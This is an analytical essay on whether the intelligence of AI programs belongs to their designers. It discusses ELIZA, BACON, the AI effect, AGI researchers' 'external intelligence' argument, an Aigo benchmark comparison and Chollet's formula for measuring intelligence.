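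Users can make the same mistake even without a label. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and applied a stock pattern to it, making changes such as replacing "my" with "your". If the user mentioned their mother, it could reply "Tell me more about your family". When it found no keyword, it replied with a remark such as "Please go on".

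Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, though the program had no reasons for what it said. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

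### Who prepared the problem?

A program can also look clever because people have done the difficult part before it starts. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued this in their 1992 paper "High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy". They thought that much of intelligence is deciding which features of a messy situation matter and how to describe them, and that AI researchers were doing this themselves and leaving the rest to their programs.

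One of their targets was BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others that rediscovered scientific laws from data, including Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to go round. BACON looks for patterns in columns of numbers. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other. If one rises as the other falls, it multiplies them. It stops when it gets a quantity that stays the same. With simplified figures, the search goes like this:

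| Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so BACON computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is always 1, as Kepler's third law predicts.

Kepler, however, had to work out that distance and period were the quantities to compare, rather than starting with two columns headed D and P. He spent years on other ideas, including a scheme that fitted the planets' orbits around the five regular solids. Simon himself helped to show how much easier the problem is once somebody has prepared it. When he and Yulin Qin gave students the bare numbers, some found the law within about an hour.

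Chalmers and his colleagues made a similar complaint about the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program for finding analogies based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory. It takes two written descriptions and looks for relations that match. For example, one description might have the sun attracting planets that revolve around it, and the other a nucleus attracting electrons that revolve around it. The program then matches the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. It ranks whole systems of connected relations above isolated similarities, and it ignores facts such as the sun's colour. But whoever wrote the descriptions had already left out sunspots and moons and had used the same words, "attracts" and "revolves around", in both, which left little of the analogy for the program to discover.

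Kenneth Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues replied in 1998, in "Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception". They argued that matching two descriptions is a separate stage of analogy, which researchers can study without explaining where the descriptions come from. They added that some of the descriptions came from other programs, such as one that reasoned about physical processes, rather than from people writing them for the purpose. They also made the same criticism of Copycat, a program from Hofstadter's own group. Copycat solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to?", and the program itself determines whether to treat the second string as six letters or three pairs. But its designers had written every concept it could use by hand, for a tiny world of letters, whereas the Structure-Mapping Engine used one matching procedure on many subjects.

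The reply defends the program well as a model of matching, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that a program given tidy descriptions of the solar system and the atom has discovered the analogy between them. The charge against Copycat also seems fair, and it suggests how hard it is to keep the designers' choices out of any program. Researchers do not always have a reason to try, because a good benchmark score counts equally whether the program or its designers did the thinking. This is part of what Voss and Jovanović call the "Narrow AI Trap".

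### Repairing the result

People also help a machine after it has produced its output. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Artificial Experts* (1990) that users constantly repair a machine's shortcomings, usually without noticing, and then credit the machine with the repaired result.

He used the pocket calculator as an example. Suppose a man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall has to enter his height in centimetres on a form. He works out that this is 69 inches, remembers that an inch is 2.54 centimetres, and multiplies the two on a calculator, which shows 175.26. This gives his height to a tenth of a millimetre, which is absurd, since people shrink by more than that during the day. So he writes 175. If someone asks, he'll say that the calculator converted his height.

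The calculator did the multiplication perfectly. The man turned the question into a sum, and he knew how precise a height on a form should be because he had lived among people who fill in forms. Collins thought that such knowledge comes from belonging to a society. Nobody notices that the calculator lacks this knowledge, because everybody who uses one already has it.

One objection is that people also repair each other's mistakes. A listener fills in a mumbled word and a secretary corrects her manager's spelling, and we still think the speaker and the manager are intelligent. But people correct each other, while the calculator never corrects its user. Collins's example is dated in this respect, because current language models routinely make sense of misspelled and half-finished questions. Their users still repair the answers, by rewording a request that went wrong, picking the best of several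 drafts or quietly deleting an invented reference. A friend who is then shown only the final version sees the combined work of the user and the model. Lenat's morning weeding of Eurisko was also repair, but he noticed it and gave a figure.

### The AI effect

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook intelligence that is there. People stop regarding an achievement as a sign of intelligence once a machine has managed it, a pattern researchers call the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described it in *Machines Who Think*, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand a piece of AI, they call it just computation. For example, getting machines to read printed text was once a central problem of the field, and office scanners now do it.

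The best-known summary is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Hofstadter credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His version implies that once a machine can do something, it no longer counts as intelligence in people either.

Some of this is plain prejudice. The objection that a program is "only arithmetic" applies to every program on a digital computer, so it is no reason to think less of one in particular. But changing one's mind can also be reasonable. Many people respected chess as a test of intelligence because they assumed that a machine would need a wide range of other abilities to play it well. Deep Blue played it well without them, so these people were right to conclude that chess was a worse test than they had thought.

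Lenat thought less of AM once he understood it better, which sounds like the AI effect. But his explanation also implied that the method would fail on long definitions, which he could check, and it did fail. An explanation that identifies what a program cannot do is a good reason to think less of it, but merely having an explanation is not.

### What researchers believed about language models

If researchers generally saw intelligence that was not there, they would probably see it in chatbots, which are far more fluent than ELIZA. Højer and colleagues asked researchers whether they do, using a questionnaire sent through academic mailing lists, social media and their own contacts between November 2024 and January 2025. They received 303 complete responses from people in fields such as language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and linguistics.

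Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on large language models were intelligent, including 3% who agreed strongly. About 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be intelligent. Given a list of living things and machines, more respondents called ants intelligent than called language models intelligent, and language models ranked just above amoebas.

The survey also asked respondents what "intelligence" means. From a list of ten criteria, 86% chose generalisation as relevant, 83% chose adaptability and 83% chose reasoning. These choices varied little by field or seniority. For each of these three criteria, more than half said that current systems lacked it. Most respondents (62%) thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

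Opinions of the systems themselves varied more. About 56% of students considered them intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers did not. Respondents whose main field was AI were among the most sceptical, with about 73% disagreeing, which doesn't suggest that people in the field overestimate their own products. But the 16% who said that one of their goals was to create intelligent technology were more likely than the others to think it already existed.

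These figures need some caution. The respondents were volunteers, mostly academics working in north-western Europe and North America. They had to treat intelligence as something that a system either has or lacks, and several objected that it is a matter of degree. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish. Højer and colleagues suspect that those who quit found intelligence too hard to define, although people abandon online surveys for many reasons. Also, 47% did not mark language models as lacking a body, so some respondents cannot have gone through the list very carefully. The respondents answered more than a year before the models that solved the Erdős problems appeared, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would say now.

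Wishful thinking might explain the link between wanting to build intelligence and seeing it, but it might equally be that people who consider intelligent machines possible are the ones who set out to build them. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Conversely, researchers who study technology's effects on society were more likely than others to disagree strongly that the systems are intelligent.

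Proof that a researcher was biased would be a reason to ignore her opinion of her program, but it would not show that the program was unintelligent. A father who thinks his daughter is a brilliant pianist is a poor witness, but he may be right. To find out whether the program is intelligent, one has to ask somebody else or, better, find a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

Most of the critics in this dispute were in effect proposing to test how much of a program's performance survives when the procedure is renamed, when someone who does not know the answer writes the description, or when users are forbidden to tidy up the output. Very little of ELIZA's performance survives, because the user supplied the sense in the conversation. AM would still print a correct definition of the primes unobserved, but people had to say which of its many other concepts were worth having.

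Eurisko's victories are not in doubt. Experienced players jeered at its 1981 fleet for having almost no large weapons and at its 1982 fleet for having no armour, but both fleets won. The wins cannot confirm Lenat's 60/40 split of the credit, though, because the same fleets would have won if he had designed them entirely by himself.

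## Why do some AGI researchers credit narrow AI's intelligence to its designers?

Lenat claimed about 60% of the credit for the victories of one program, Eurisko. Some researchers who want to build AGI make a similar claim about narrow AI as a whole. They argue that its intelligence belongs mostly to its designers, and that a generally intelligent machine would need intelligence of its own. This criticism of narrow AI led to the term AGI.

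### An old aim under a new name

When John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the first AI research project in 1955, they hoped to build machines that could learn and reason as people do. The founders of the AGI movement describe what followed as a retreat. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang recalls that after several ambitious projects missed their declared goals, researchers turned to practical problems and single abilities to restore the field's reputation. A standard textbook praised this as the period when AI adopted the scientific method, but Wang thought the field had given up its original dream.

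By 2001 several researchers wanted to return to that dream, and they planned a book together. When Voss (2002) published his chapter, *Essentials of general intelligence*, the book's working title was *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, which implied that other AI work was not real AI. Voss and Jovanović credit the term AGI to Voss, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, writes that he launched the term as the book's title after discussions with Voss, Legg, Wang and others. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the term in 1997.

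### What stays outside the system

Voss and Jovanović do not number the steps of their argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. AI began as an attempt to build machines with a general ability to learn and solve problems.
2. When this proved too hard, the field turned to particular problems, which programmers and data scientists solved by their own ingenuity.
3. The ability to work out a solution, and to find a new one when circumstances change, therefore stayed with those people.
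4. General intelligence requires that ability to be in the system.
5. So a narrow system does not have general intelligence, however well it performs, and solving more set problems in the same way will not produce it.

Suppose a bank asks a data scientist to detect card fraud. She decides that the size, place and timing of purchases matter, collects labelled examples, and trains a model that catches more fraud than any clerk could. Then the thieves switch to hundreds of tiny purchases. The model misses them, and she notices, works out why and retrains it on new data. Voss and Jovanović would call her part in this external intelligence. Internal intelligence would be the system's own ability to do what she did. They contrast the two in a table, which in slightly simplified wording reads:

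| External, fixed | Internal, adaptive |
|---|---|
| Having knowledge and skills, or coding them in | Acquiring knowledge and skills |
| Abilities that are tied to one domain and relatively fixed, whether rules or statistics | Continuous, cumulative learning that is general and sensitive to context |
| Improvements that start from outside | Improvements that come from the system's autonomy and experience |

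A system can be in the right-hand column on one row and the left-hand column on another, because "internal intelligence" covers several properties and a system may have only some of them. AlphaZero acquired its knowledge of chess by playing, so it counts as internal on the first row. But each trained network could play only one game, and any improvement to the training method had to come from DeepMind's engineers.

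Voss had made a more careful version of the claim in 2002. He wrote that when people select and format data before giving it to a program, as is common, they often fail to realise that "this additional intelligence resides in the human, not the software". The word "additional" allows the software to have some intelligence too.

### The Narrow AI Trap

Voss and Jovanović think that even AGI researchers drift back into narrow AI work, because people naturally want to show as much progress as they can as quickly as possible. They call this the Narrow AI Trap.

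A team might be building a program that is supposed to learn from experience how to manage a diary. A week before a demonstration for investors, the program keeps booking calls with Tokyo at three in the morning. Getting it to learn about time zones might take months, but a programmer can write a rule in an hour. The demonstration goes well, but the program still hasn't learned about time zones and can handle only the cases the rule covers. The team has spent the week on work that it will eventually have to remove.

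Voss and Jovanović blame incentives for much of this. Academics have to publish, companies need impressive demonstrations to raise money, and most researchers try to beat existing benchmarks rather than replace them. They add that an early AGI would do very badly on those benchmarks, so a team on the right path would seem to be failing.

This is plausible, but it is also convenient for anyone whose system does badly. A project that was getting nowhere would have the same low scores and could offer the same excuse. To tell the two apart, one could give both systems a series of unfamiliar tasks and count how often their programmers had to step in. (Chollet turned a similar concern into a formal measure.)

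### Skill and the ability to gain it

Wang bases his version of the argument on defining an intelligent system as one that can "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The second half of the definition sets three conditions. The system has finite computing power and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, meaning that nobody restricts what the tasks can be about. A household robot would meet these conditions if it had to deal with a smoke alarm while cooking, and then with a bird in the chimney, which its makers had never considered.

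By this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, however impressive. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already distinguished what a system can do from what it can learn to do, and argued that only the second shows how intelligent it is. For any fixed set of test problems, someone can design a program that solves only those problems.

*Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018), which Wang wrote with colleagues, puts this in mathematical terms. If S(t) is a score for the problems a system can solve at time t, the system's intelligence is the rate at which that score is rising, S′(t). A conventional program might always score 90, so its rate is zero. A learner that starts at 10 and gains 5 points a month has a rate of 5. It is worse at solving problems for the first 16 months, but more intelligent throughout. Wang and his colleagues think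 that most machine learning resembles neither, because its score rises towards a ceiling and its rate falls towards zero. They want an AGI whose score keeps rising at a steady rate.

Taken literally, the formula implies that AlphaZero was highly intelligent at chess during its day of training and not intelligent at all once training stopped. It also implies that a surgeon with little left to learn about surgery is less intelligent than she was as a student. Wang presumably cares about how well the surgeon would learn something new if she had to, but S′(t) only measures how fast she is actually improving.

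In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson also offer an unusual explanation of the AI effect. They argue that people who stop respecting a task once a machine can do it have noticed a real difference. The machine follows a fixed procedure, while a person facing the same problem twice may approach it differently the second time. This explains the reaction to Deep Blue fairly well. But it is less clear that variation is a virtue, since a program could vary its procedure at random without becoming any cleverer.

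Goertzel reaches a similar position by asking what the designers foresaw. He says AI researchers broadly agree that a generally intelligent system should handle situations "quite different from those anticipated by its creators". A narrow system typically needs some human reprogramming or reconfiguration if its task or context changes even a little. The fraud detector lacks this ability to adapt independently.

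Language models could discuss more subjects than any one person, which made "narrow" an awkward word for them, so Goertzel proposed "closed-scope" instead. In his view, their scope is wide but limited to a subset of the tasks that people had demonstrated on the internet by the time of training. Human intelligence, by contrast, is open-ended, which is why the internet is full of things that nobody knew how to do a century ago. The new term implies that such models will fail outside the range of what people have already shown them, so it makes a prediction even if one suspects him of moving the goalposts. He was writing about the models of mid-2023. Astra's solutions to the Erdős problems were not on the internet, but examples of mathematical proof were, so whether the solutions count against him depends on how narrowly one defines a task.

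### Building its own structure

Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, objects to the way people build AI systems. In the MIRI interview *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014), he compares the designer to a construction worker who places each module by hand. He calls such methods "constructionist" and says that they assume a designer outside the system. In *A New Constructivist AI* (2012), he says they produce systems that work in a limited domain and break down easily. He argues that intelligence needs functions such as attention and learning to run through the whole system, and that no architecture had yet combined them all.

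His alternative is "constructivist" AI, in which people write a small seed and the system builds the rest of itself from experience. The word comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought children construct their understanding of the world by acting on it. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023) reviews the programs this idea inspired. An early one, by Gary Drescher, recorded small units of context, action and result, such as "I see my hand at position X, I move it back, I see it at position Y", so Drescher did not have to program in what a hand does when it moves. The program could chain these units together, split off more specific ones and invent new items to explain regularities it could not see directly.

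To rebuild itself sensibly, a system also needs a description of itself. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) is the blueprint for AERA, an architecture Thórisson developed with Eric Nivel and others. It requires the system to represent its own structure in a form it can analyse and rewrite, and to learn all the time rather than only during a training stage. Thórisson wants the architecture itself to grow, which is more than Goertzel asks for, since a system could handle unforeseen situations with an architecture that never changed, as adult humans largely do.

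### Who created the knowledge?

The physicist David Deutsch (2019) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that new knowledge comes from making creative guesses and criticizing them. He doesn't think Bayesian updating, the standard rule for adjusting probabilities to fit new evidence, fully explains this process. For example, a detective with three suspects can use the rule to shift her suspicion from one to another, but she can't use it to think of a fourth.

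Designers therefore have difficulty getting new knowledge from a program. Deutsch illustrates this with dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he imagines asking programmers to write a program that explains dark matter, and giving them a list of acceptable explanations. If the program produced one of them, it would not have explained anything new, because whoever wrote the list had already created every explanation on it.

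This is a good argument against specifying the answers, but designers can often specify a test instead, such as checkmate or a proof that Lean accepts. The program can then find something that was not in the specification, as Astra did. Nobody has a comparable test for explanations of dark matter. Testing predictions helps, but many explanations can fit the same observations, and choosing between them takes the sort of judgement that Deutsch wants the program to have.

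Deutsch also proposed an experiment to test whose knowledge a program uses. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* describes how he would apply it to programs that evolve a way for a robot to walk. If a programmer writes the routines that evolution varies, some of the knowledge of how to walk may come from her. Deutsch would feed in random numbers and see whether the robot still learned to walk. He expects it to fail, and concedes that success would undermine his view. AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, passed something like this test for Go, though a strict follower of Deutsch could say that its designers' knowledge entered through the network and the search.

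William Dembski, a mathematician best known for defending intelligent design, takes the argument furthest. In *Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*, he imagines a library that contains every search algorithm ever written, for chess, medical diagnosis and everything else. He thinks this library would not be intelligent and would at best "pay homage to the programmers" and to the people whose behaviour served as training data. Somebody would still have to decide which algorithm suits the problem at hand. A standard chess program, for example, would make many illegal moves if knights and bishops swapped the way they move. AI would need a master algorithm to make these choices, a homunculus, or little man inside the machine. Dembski sees no sign of one and doubts there ever will be, though he says he is not offering a strict proof of impossibility.

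Dembski supports his doubts with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But the theorems apply equally to people, who manage because the problems they actually meet have much in common. A machine could exploit the same regularities. His homunculus argument has a similar weakness. If choosing a method always required a separate kind of chooser, the human brain would need one too, and so would the chooser. Dembski avoids this regress only by denying that people are machines, which is a much bigger claim than the one he set out to defend. His evidence is also dated, since he wrote when he could still call machine translation a dud.

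### Does being designed make the intelligence someone else's?

All these researchers except Dembski expect that people will be able to build AGI, and most of them are trying to. If being designed were enough to make a system's intelligence belong to its designers, no artificial system could have internal intelligence, and their projects would be pointless. The argument must therefore depend on what the designers put into the system.

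A company could use either of two programs to answer its telephone. One contains a rule for each of fifty kinds of call, and the other contains a method for learning to handle calls. People designed both, and the second may well have taken more ingenuity. When a fifty-first kind of call arrives, the first program fails, while the second has some chance of working out how to handle it. The difference between them is how much the designers still have to do afterwards, rather than how much intelligence went into the design.

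Wang divides the work in this way in NARS, his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. The designers supply its language, its rules of inference and the mechanism that decides what to work on next. Its beliefs are supposed to come from experience. NARS attaches two numbers to each belief: its frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and its confidence, which depends on how much evidence there is. If w is the total evidence and w⁺ the part in favour, then

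frequency = w⁺ / w, and confidence = w / (w + k),

where k is a constant, usually 1. After seeing one swan, which was white, the system believes that swans are white with frequency 1 but confidence only 0.5. After ten swans, nine of them white, the frequency falls to 0.9 and the confidence rises to about 0.91. Wang had to supply the formulas, but they contain no information about swans.

A machine's goals can also come from its designers. Thórisson, in *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence*, assumes that a designer will give a machine its top-level goals, just as evolution gave living things the drives to survive and reproduce. The comparison is helpful because nobody credits evolution with a fox's cunning, but it is imperfect because evolution has no intelligence. An engineer does, and she may have used it to solve the problem that her machine appears to be solving.

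Human teaching is harder to classify. Voss and Jovanović say that their kind of AI needs a carefully designed curriculum rather than a mass of unselected text. But by the standard Voss set in 2002, the intelligence used to select a program's data belongs to the people who select it. His answer, also from 2002, is that guidance may speed up learning so long as the system can acquire knowledge by itself. That is reasonable, and most people think of schoolchildren the same way. But developers of language models could say the same about the examples they write, so the presence of human teachers cannot distinguish AGI from narrow AI.

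Premise 3 combines a strong claim with a weak one. The strong claim, that narrow AI's solutions come from its designers, is false of Samuel's checkers program and of every later system that has found solutions its designers could not. The rest of the argument depends on the weak claim, that people have to step in when the task changes, which is true of AlphaZero and the fraud detector. Saying "the intelligence belongs to the designers" is misleading because it suggests the strong claim.

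### A difference of degree or of kind

Even if narrow systems lack this ability, they might gain it gradually. The argument's conclusion therefore also depends on assuming that narrow AI does not become general AI as it improves.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, considers it a fallacy to assume that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI, so that any progress in one is progress towards the other. This was the first of five common fallacies about AI that she listed at a workshop in March 2021. According to the workshop's report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), she argued that the intelligence of a chess computer may differ significantly from that of a person in everyday life, and that advances in the first may not apply to the second. This is a reason not to take the continuum for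 granted, but it does not show that there is no continuum.

Other AGI researchers are more definite. Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" holds that creating broad intelligence is "qualitatively different" from creating narrow intelligence, though he adds that AI researchers are far from agreeing on it. A summary of a talk by Deutsch, Deutsch and Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the claim that, as a computer program, AI is the opposite of AGI. Wang compares general intelligence to a pair of hands. People can make a better tool for any one job, but a set of tools cannot replace the hands that use them.

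Voss wrote in 2002 that generality lies on a continuum, from hard-coded responses through the flexibility of a dog to human learning. He also saw a drawback to greater generality, arguing that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if IBM had designed it to learn languages and direct air traffic too.

These views are partly compatible. Generality could come in degrees even if the methods of narrow AI stop working at some point, just as distance comes in degrees but better walking won't get anyone across the Atlantic. Whether those methods do stop working depends on the methods themselves, not on how we define intelligence. Games offer some evidence for a continuum, since DeepMind's engineers built in less at each step from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero to MuZero. But all of this happened within games that have a clear winner, and people made each of the changes.

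Two speakers at the Santa Fe workshop disagreed about whether narrow skill counts as intelligence. Dennett reserved the word for the ability to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". He used "competence" for being very good at a task without understanding its purpose, as an insect larva may be. David Krakauer, the institute's president, was more willing to call a narrow skill intelligent. He had studied people who solve Rubik's cubes, and described intelligence as acquiring rules and representations, often from one's community, that make problems easier to solve. In his view, a skill can still be intelligence in a person who learned it almost entirely from others.

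Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that the field needs the distinction. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), a reply to Wang, Stone accepts Wang's definition as one among many and praises how well it fits Wang's research. But he holds a "big tent" view of the field and objects to using a narrow definition to dictate what counts as AI. He sees no need for a separate term such as AGI, because AI can include both narrow and broad research. He also complains that Wang's definition is not exact, since it needs about two and a half pages of explanation.

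Stone is right that a definition cannot show that other people's research is misguided. If intelligence means adaptation, then Deep Blue had none, but this follows from the definition and adds no information about Deep Blue. However, his reply doesn't address the practical part of the argument, because the bank still needs its data scientist whether or not her model is called intelligent.

### What the alternative systems have done

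The best evidence for the argument would be a system built on these principles that adapts where narrow AI does not. Voss and Jovanović present Aigo as such a system. It stores what it learns in a graph of connected concepts and updates the graph while in use. Voss has a commercial interest in the argument because his company, Aigo.ai, develops the program and has sold versions of it. Goertzel also lists affiliations with several AGI ventures. In 2002, Voss left out some details of his algorithms because they were proprietary.

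In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) report a test from the end of August 2023 that compared Aigo with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The testers gave each system 419 simple statements and then asked 737 questions. Some statements corrected earlier ones, as when "Tina wants a dog and a cat" was followed by "Actually, Tina only wants a cat". An answer counted as correct if it was relevant, grammatical and based on the right information. Aigo started with only a few thousand general concepts, such as "person" and "red".

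| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Aigo | 88.89% |
| Claude 2 | 35.33% |
| GPT-4 | under 1% |

The gap is large, but Aigo's own developers designed the test, ran it and marked the answers. The same article says an outside party should ideally develop such benchmarks, to avoid tests that fit what a system can already do. Neither exact percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 737, so the marking was probably more complicated than the short description suggests.

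Voss and Jovanović say that GPT-4 was unable to perform the test, so its score does not seem to measure its ability. The version they used could take in only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and the test's more than 1,100 statements and questions would probably have exceeded that limit. Claude 2 could take in 100,000 tokens, so the length of the test does not explain its result well. Both models are now three years old, and their results are weak evidence about current models.

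It is also unclear what the test measures. Remembering that Tina now wants only a cat is learning, and Aigo did it while running, without retraining, but it requires much less than solving a new kind of problem. A database with a good enough parser could do well on the test, and the people who wrote the parser would then deserve much of the credit. Aigo did rely on hand-written rules, which Voss and Jovanović planned to replace with learned concepts.

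Its history also looks rather like the Narrow AI Trap. Early prototypes had simulated vision, hearing and touch. Later commercial versions concentrated on speech and text, and by 2023 the system no longer supported the other senses, though Voss and Jovanović planned to restore them. This doesn't make their account of the trap wrong, and they may have learned about the trap from this experience.

The evidence from the other systems is weaker. The AERA blueprint says the architecture "aspires" to make AGI possible. Its developers reported that a prototype had learned to hold a simple interview by watching people do it. This task is more open-ended than a board game, but the developers chose it themselves. The case for NARS has rested mainly on its design, and Wang and his colleagues conceded in 2018 that AGI research was still far from its goal, with no widely accepted theory and no practical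 application. Many of the programs in Johnston's review learned in small simulated worlds, such as a playpen or an office laid out as a grid.

Voss and Jovanović admit that projects of this kind have not shown enough commercial promise to attract wide use or much money, and they think the lack of money partly explains the slow progress. That may be true, but a poor idea would also have trouble raising money for twenty years, so we cannot tell from the lack of funding which explanation is right. Weak results do not refute their argument about narrow AI, since they could be right about its flaws and wrong about what to build instead.

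Mainstream researchers have achieved part of what the constructivists wanted. Johnston quotes Sutton's 1999 prediction that reinforcement learning researchers would spend the next few decades on how machines could construct their own features to represent the world. Deep networks now construct their own features, and researchers have found units inside them that respond to recognisable concepts. In most cases, though, people still decide the network's layout and when its training stops.

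## Can the designers' share be measured?

Lenat's 60/40 split of the credit for Eurisko was a guess, and Voss and Jovanović put no numbers on external and internal intelligence. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposed a formula that compares the skill a system gains with the knowledge and practice it needed. A system that started with a lot of help from its designers scores lower for the same result, but the formula doesn't divide the credit between people and machine.

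### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet argued that skill at a known task shows little about a machine's intelligence, because developers can raise that skill to any level, for example by building in knowledge. If an engineer works out how to solve a type of IQ-test puzzle and writes the method down as a program, the program will score well, but "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". Researchers have done this since the 1960s, when a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests.

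Developers can also increase a program's skill by giving it more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores an enormous table of game situations, with a good move for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries it could master any video game, because developers can generate unlimited practice, but it would fail in a situation unlike any in the table. He thought the deep learning of 2019 worked much the same way. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and within days people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

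Learning a skill from large amounts of data is different from having designers build it in. Chollet can fairly call AlphaGo Zero's learning inefficient, since it took millions of practice games, but no person supplied the strategies it found.

Chollet accepts skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in people, because nobody is born with it and a good player must therefore be good at learning. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, because its engineers built the skill in. He thinks people who complain about the AI effect are confusing the program with the intelligence of the researchers who created it.

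### New to the system, new to its developers

Researchers normally test a learning program on examples it has not seen. Chollet calls success on such examples "system-centric generalisation". He uses "developer-aware generalisation" for a stricter standard, success in situations that are new to both the system and its developers.

Suppose a programmer studies a thousand photographs of cats and dogs and writes rules for telling them apart. Her program has never processed any of them, so sorting them correctly would count as system-centric generalisation. But she has seen them, so testing developer-aware generalisation requires photographs that are new to her too. Chollet points out that the two kinds are equivalent if one treats the developer as part of the system.

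Adding more tasks to a test therefore achieves little if the developers know the tasks. Keeping them secret provides a practical test of whether a system can adapt independently, provided the tasks differ enough from familiar ones. Recognising a cat in another photograph requires only what Chollet calls local generalisation, whereas Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen requires broad generalisation, because no developer can foresee every kitchen.

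### The formula

In Chollet's formula, a learning system trains on a task and then produces a fixed program, which faces new situations in a test. With a neural network, for example, the training procedure belongs to the learning system and the finished network is the fixed program. In slightly simplified notation, the system's intelligence is

Avg over T of [ ω × θ × Σ over C of ( Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ) ]

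where:

- T is a task, and the average covers every task in a chosen range, which Chollet calls the scope.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- ω is the value people place on reaching that level.
- C is a curriculum, meaning everything that happens between the system and the task during training. The sum includes only curricula that get the system to θ.
- Pr(C) is the probability of that curriculum. A system that reaches θ only half the time therefore gets about half the credit.
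- GD is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the test goes beyond the training and what the developers built in.
- P is the system's priors, the relevant knowledge it had before training.
- E is its experience, the relevant information it received during training.

Chollet defines the last three with algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. He writes this length as H. H is small for a million zeros, because a short program can print them, and large for a record of a million coin tosses, because the program usually has to contain the whole record. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b as input. It is tiny if a and b are the same novel with different titles.

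Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches θ in the test, and Train the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. Sys₀ is the learning system before training, Sysₜ is the system at step t, and Dataₜ is what it receives at that step. Then

GD = H(Sol | Train, Sys₀) / H(Sol)

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | Sys₀)] / H(Sol)

E = Σₜ [H(Sol | Sysₜ) − H(Sol | Sysₜ, Dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

P, the measure of priors, is the fraction of the solution that the untrained system already contains. If the solution, Sol, is 1,000 bits long, but someone who could copy from the untrained system would need only 900 bits to write it, P is 0.1.

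For generalisation difficulty, Chollet gives the example of a program that has to label points on a line. In training it sees −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both. The test then includes −0.1, which is also true, so the rule fails. A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, but it takes longer to write down. GD measures how much of the solution is still missing when one has the best short training program and the untrained system to work from. (Chollet's wording describes it as the share these explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, which is what his argument needs.)

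Experience includes only information that is relevant and still new to the system. If a fast learner gets everything from the first ten of a hundred lessons, the formula excludes the ninety repetitive ones that follow, but it includes all hundred for a slow learner who needs them.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two programs learn the same card game and end up playing equally well:

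| Program | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 |

They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet's ratio is three times as high for A, which started with less and needed less practice.

The example holds the difficulty equal to keep the arithmetic simple, which overstates B's score. If B already contains 0.8 of the solution, at most 0.2 can be missing, so its developer-aware difficulty cannot be more than 0.2 and its ratio is at most 0.2/1.5, or about 0.13. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers a system's score in two ways, by raising P and by limiting GD. A program that contained the whole solution from the start would score zero, however well it played.

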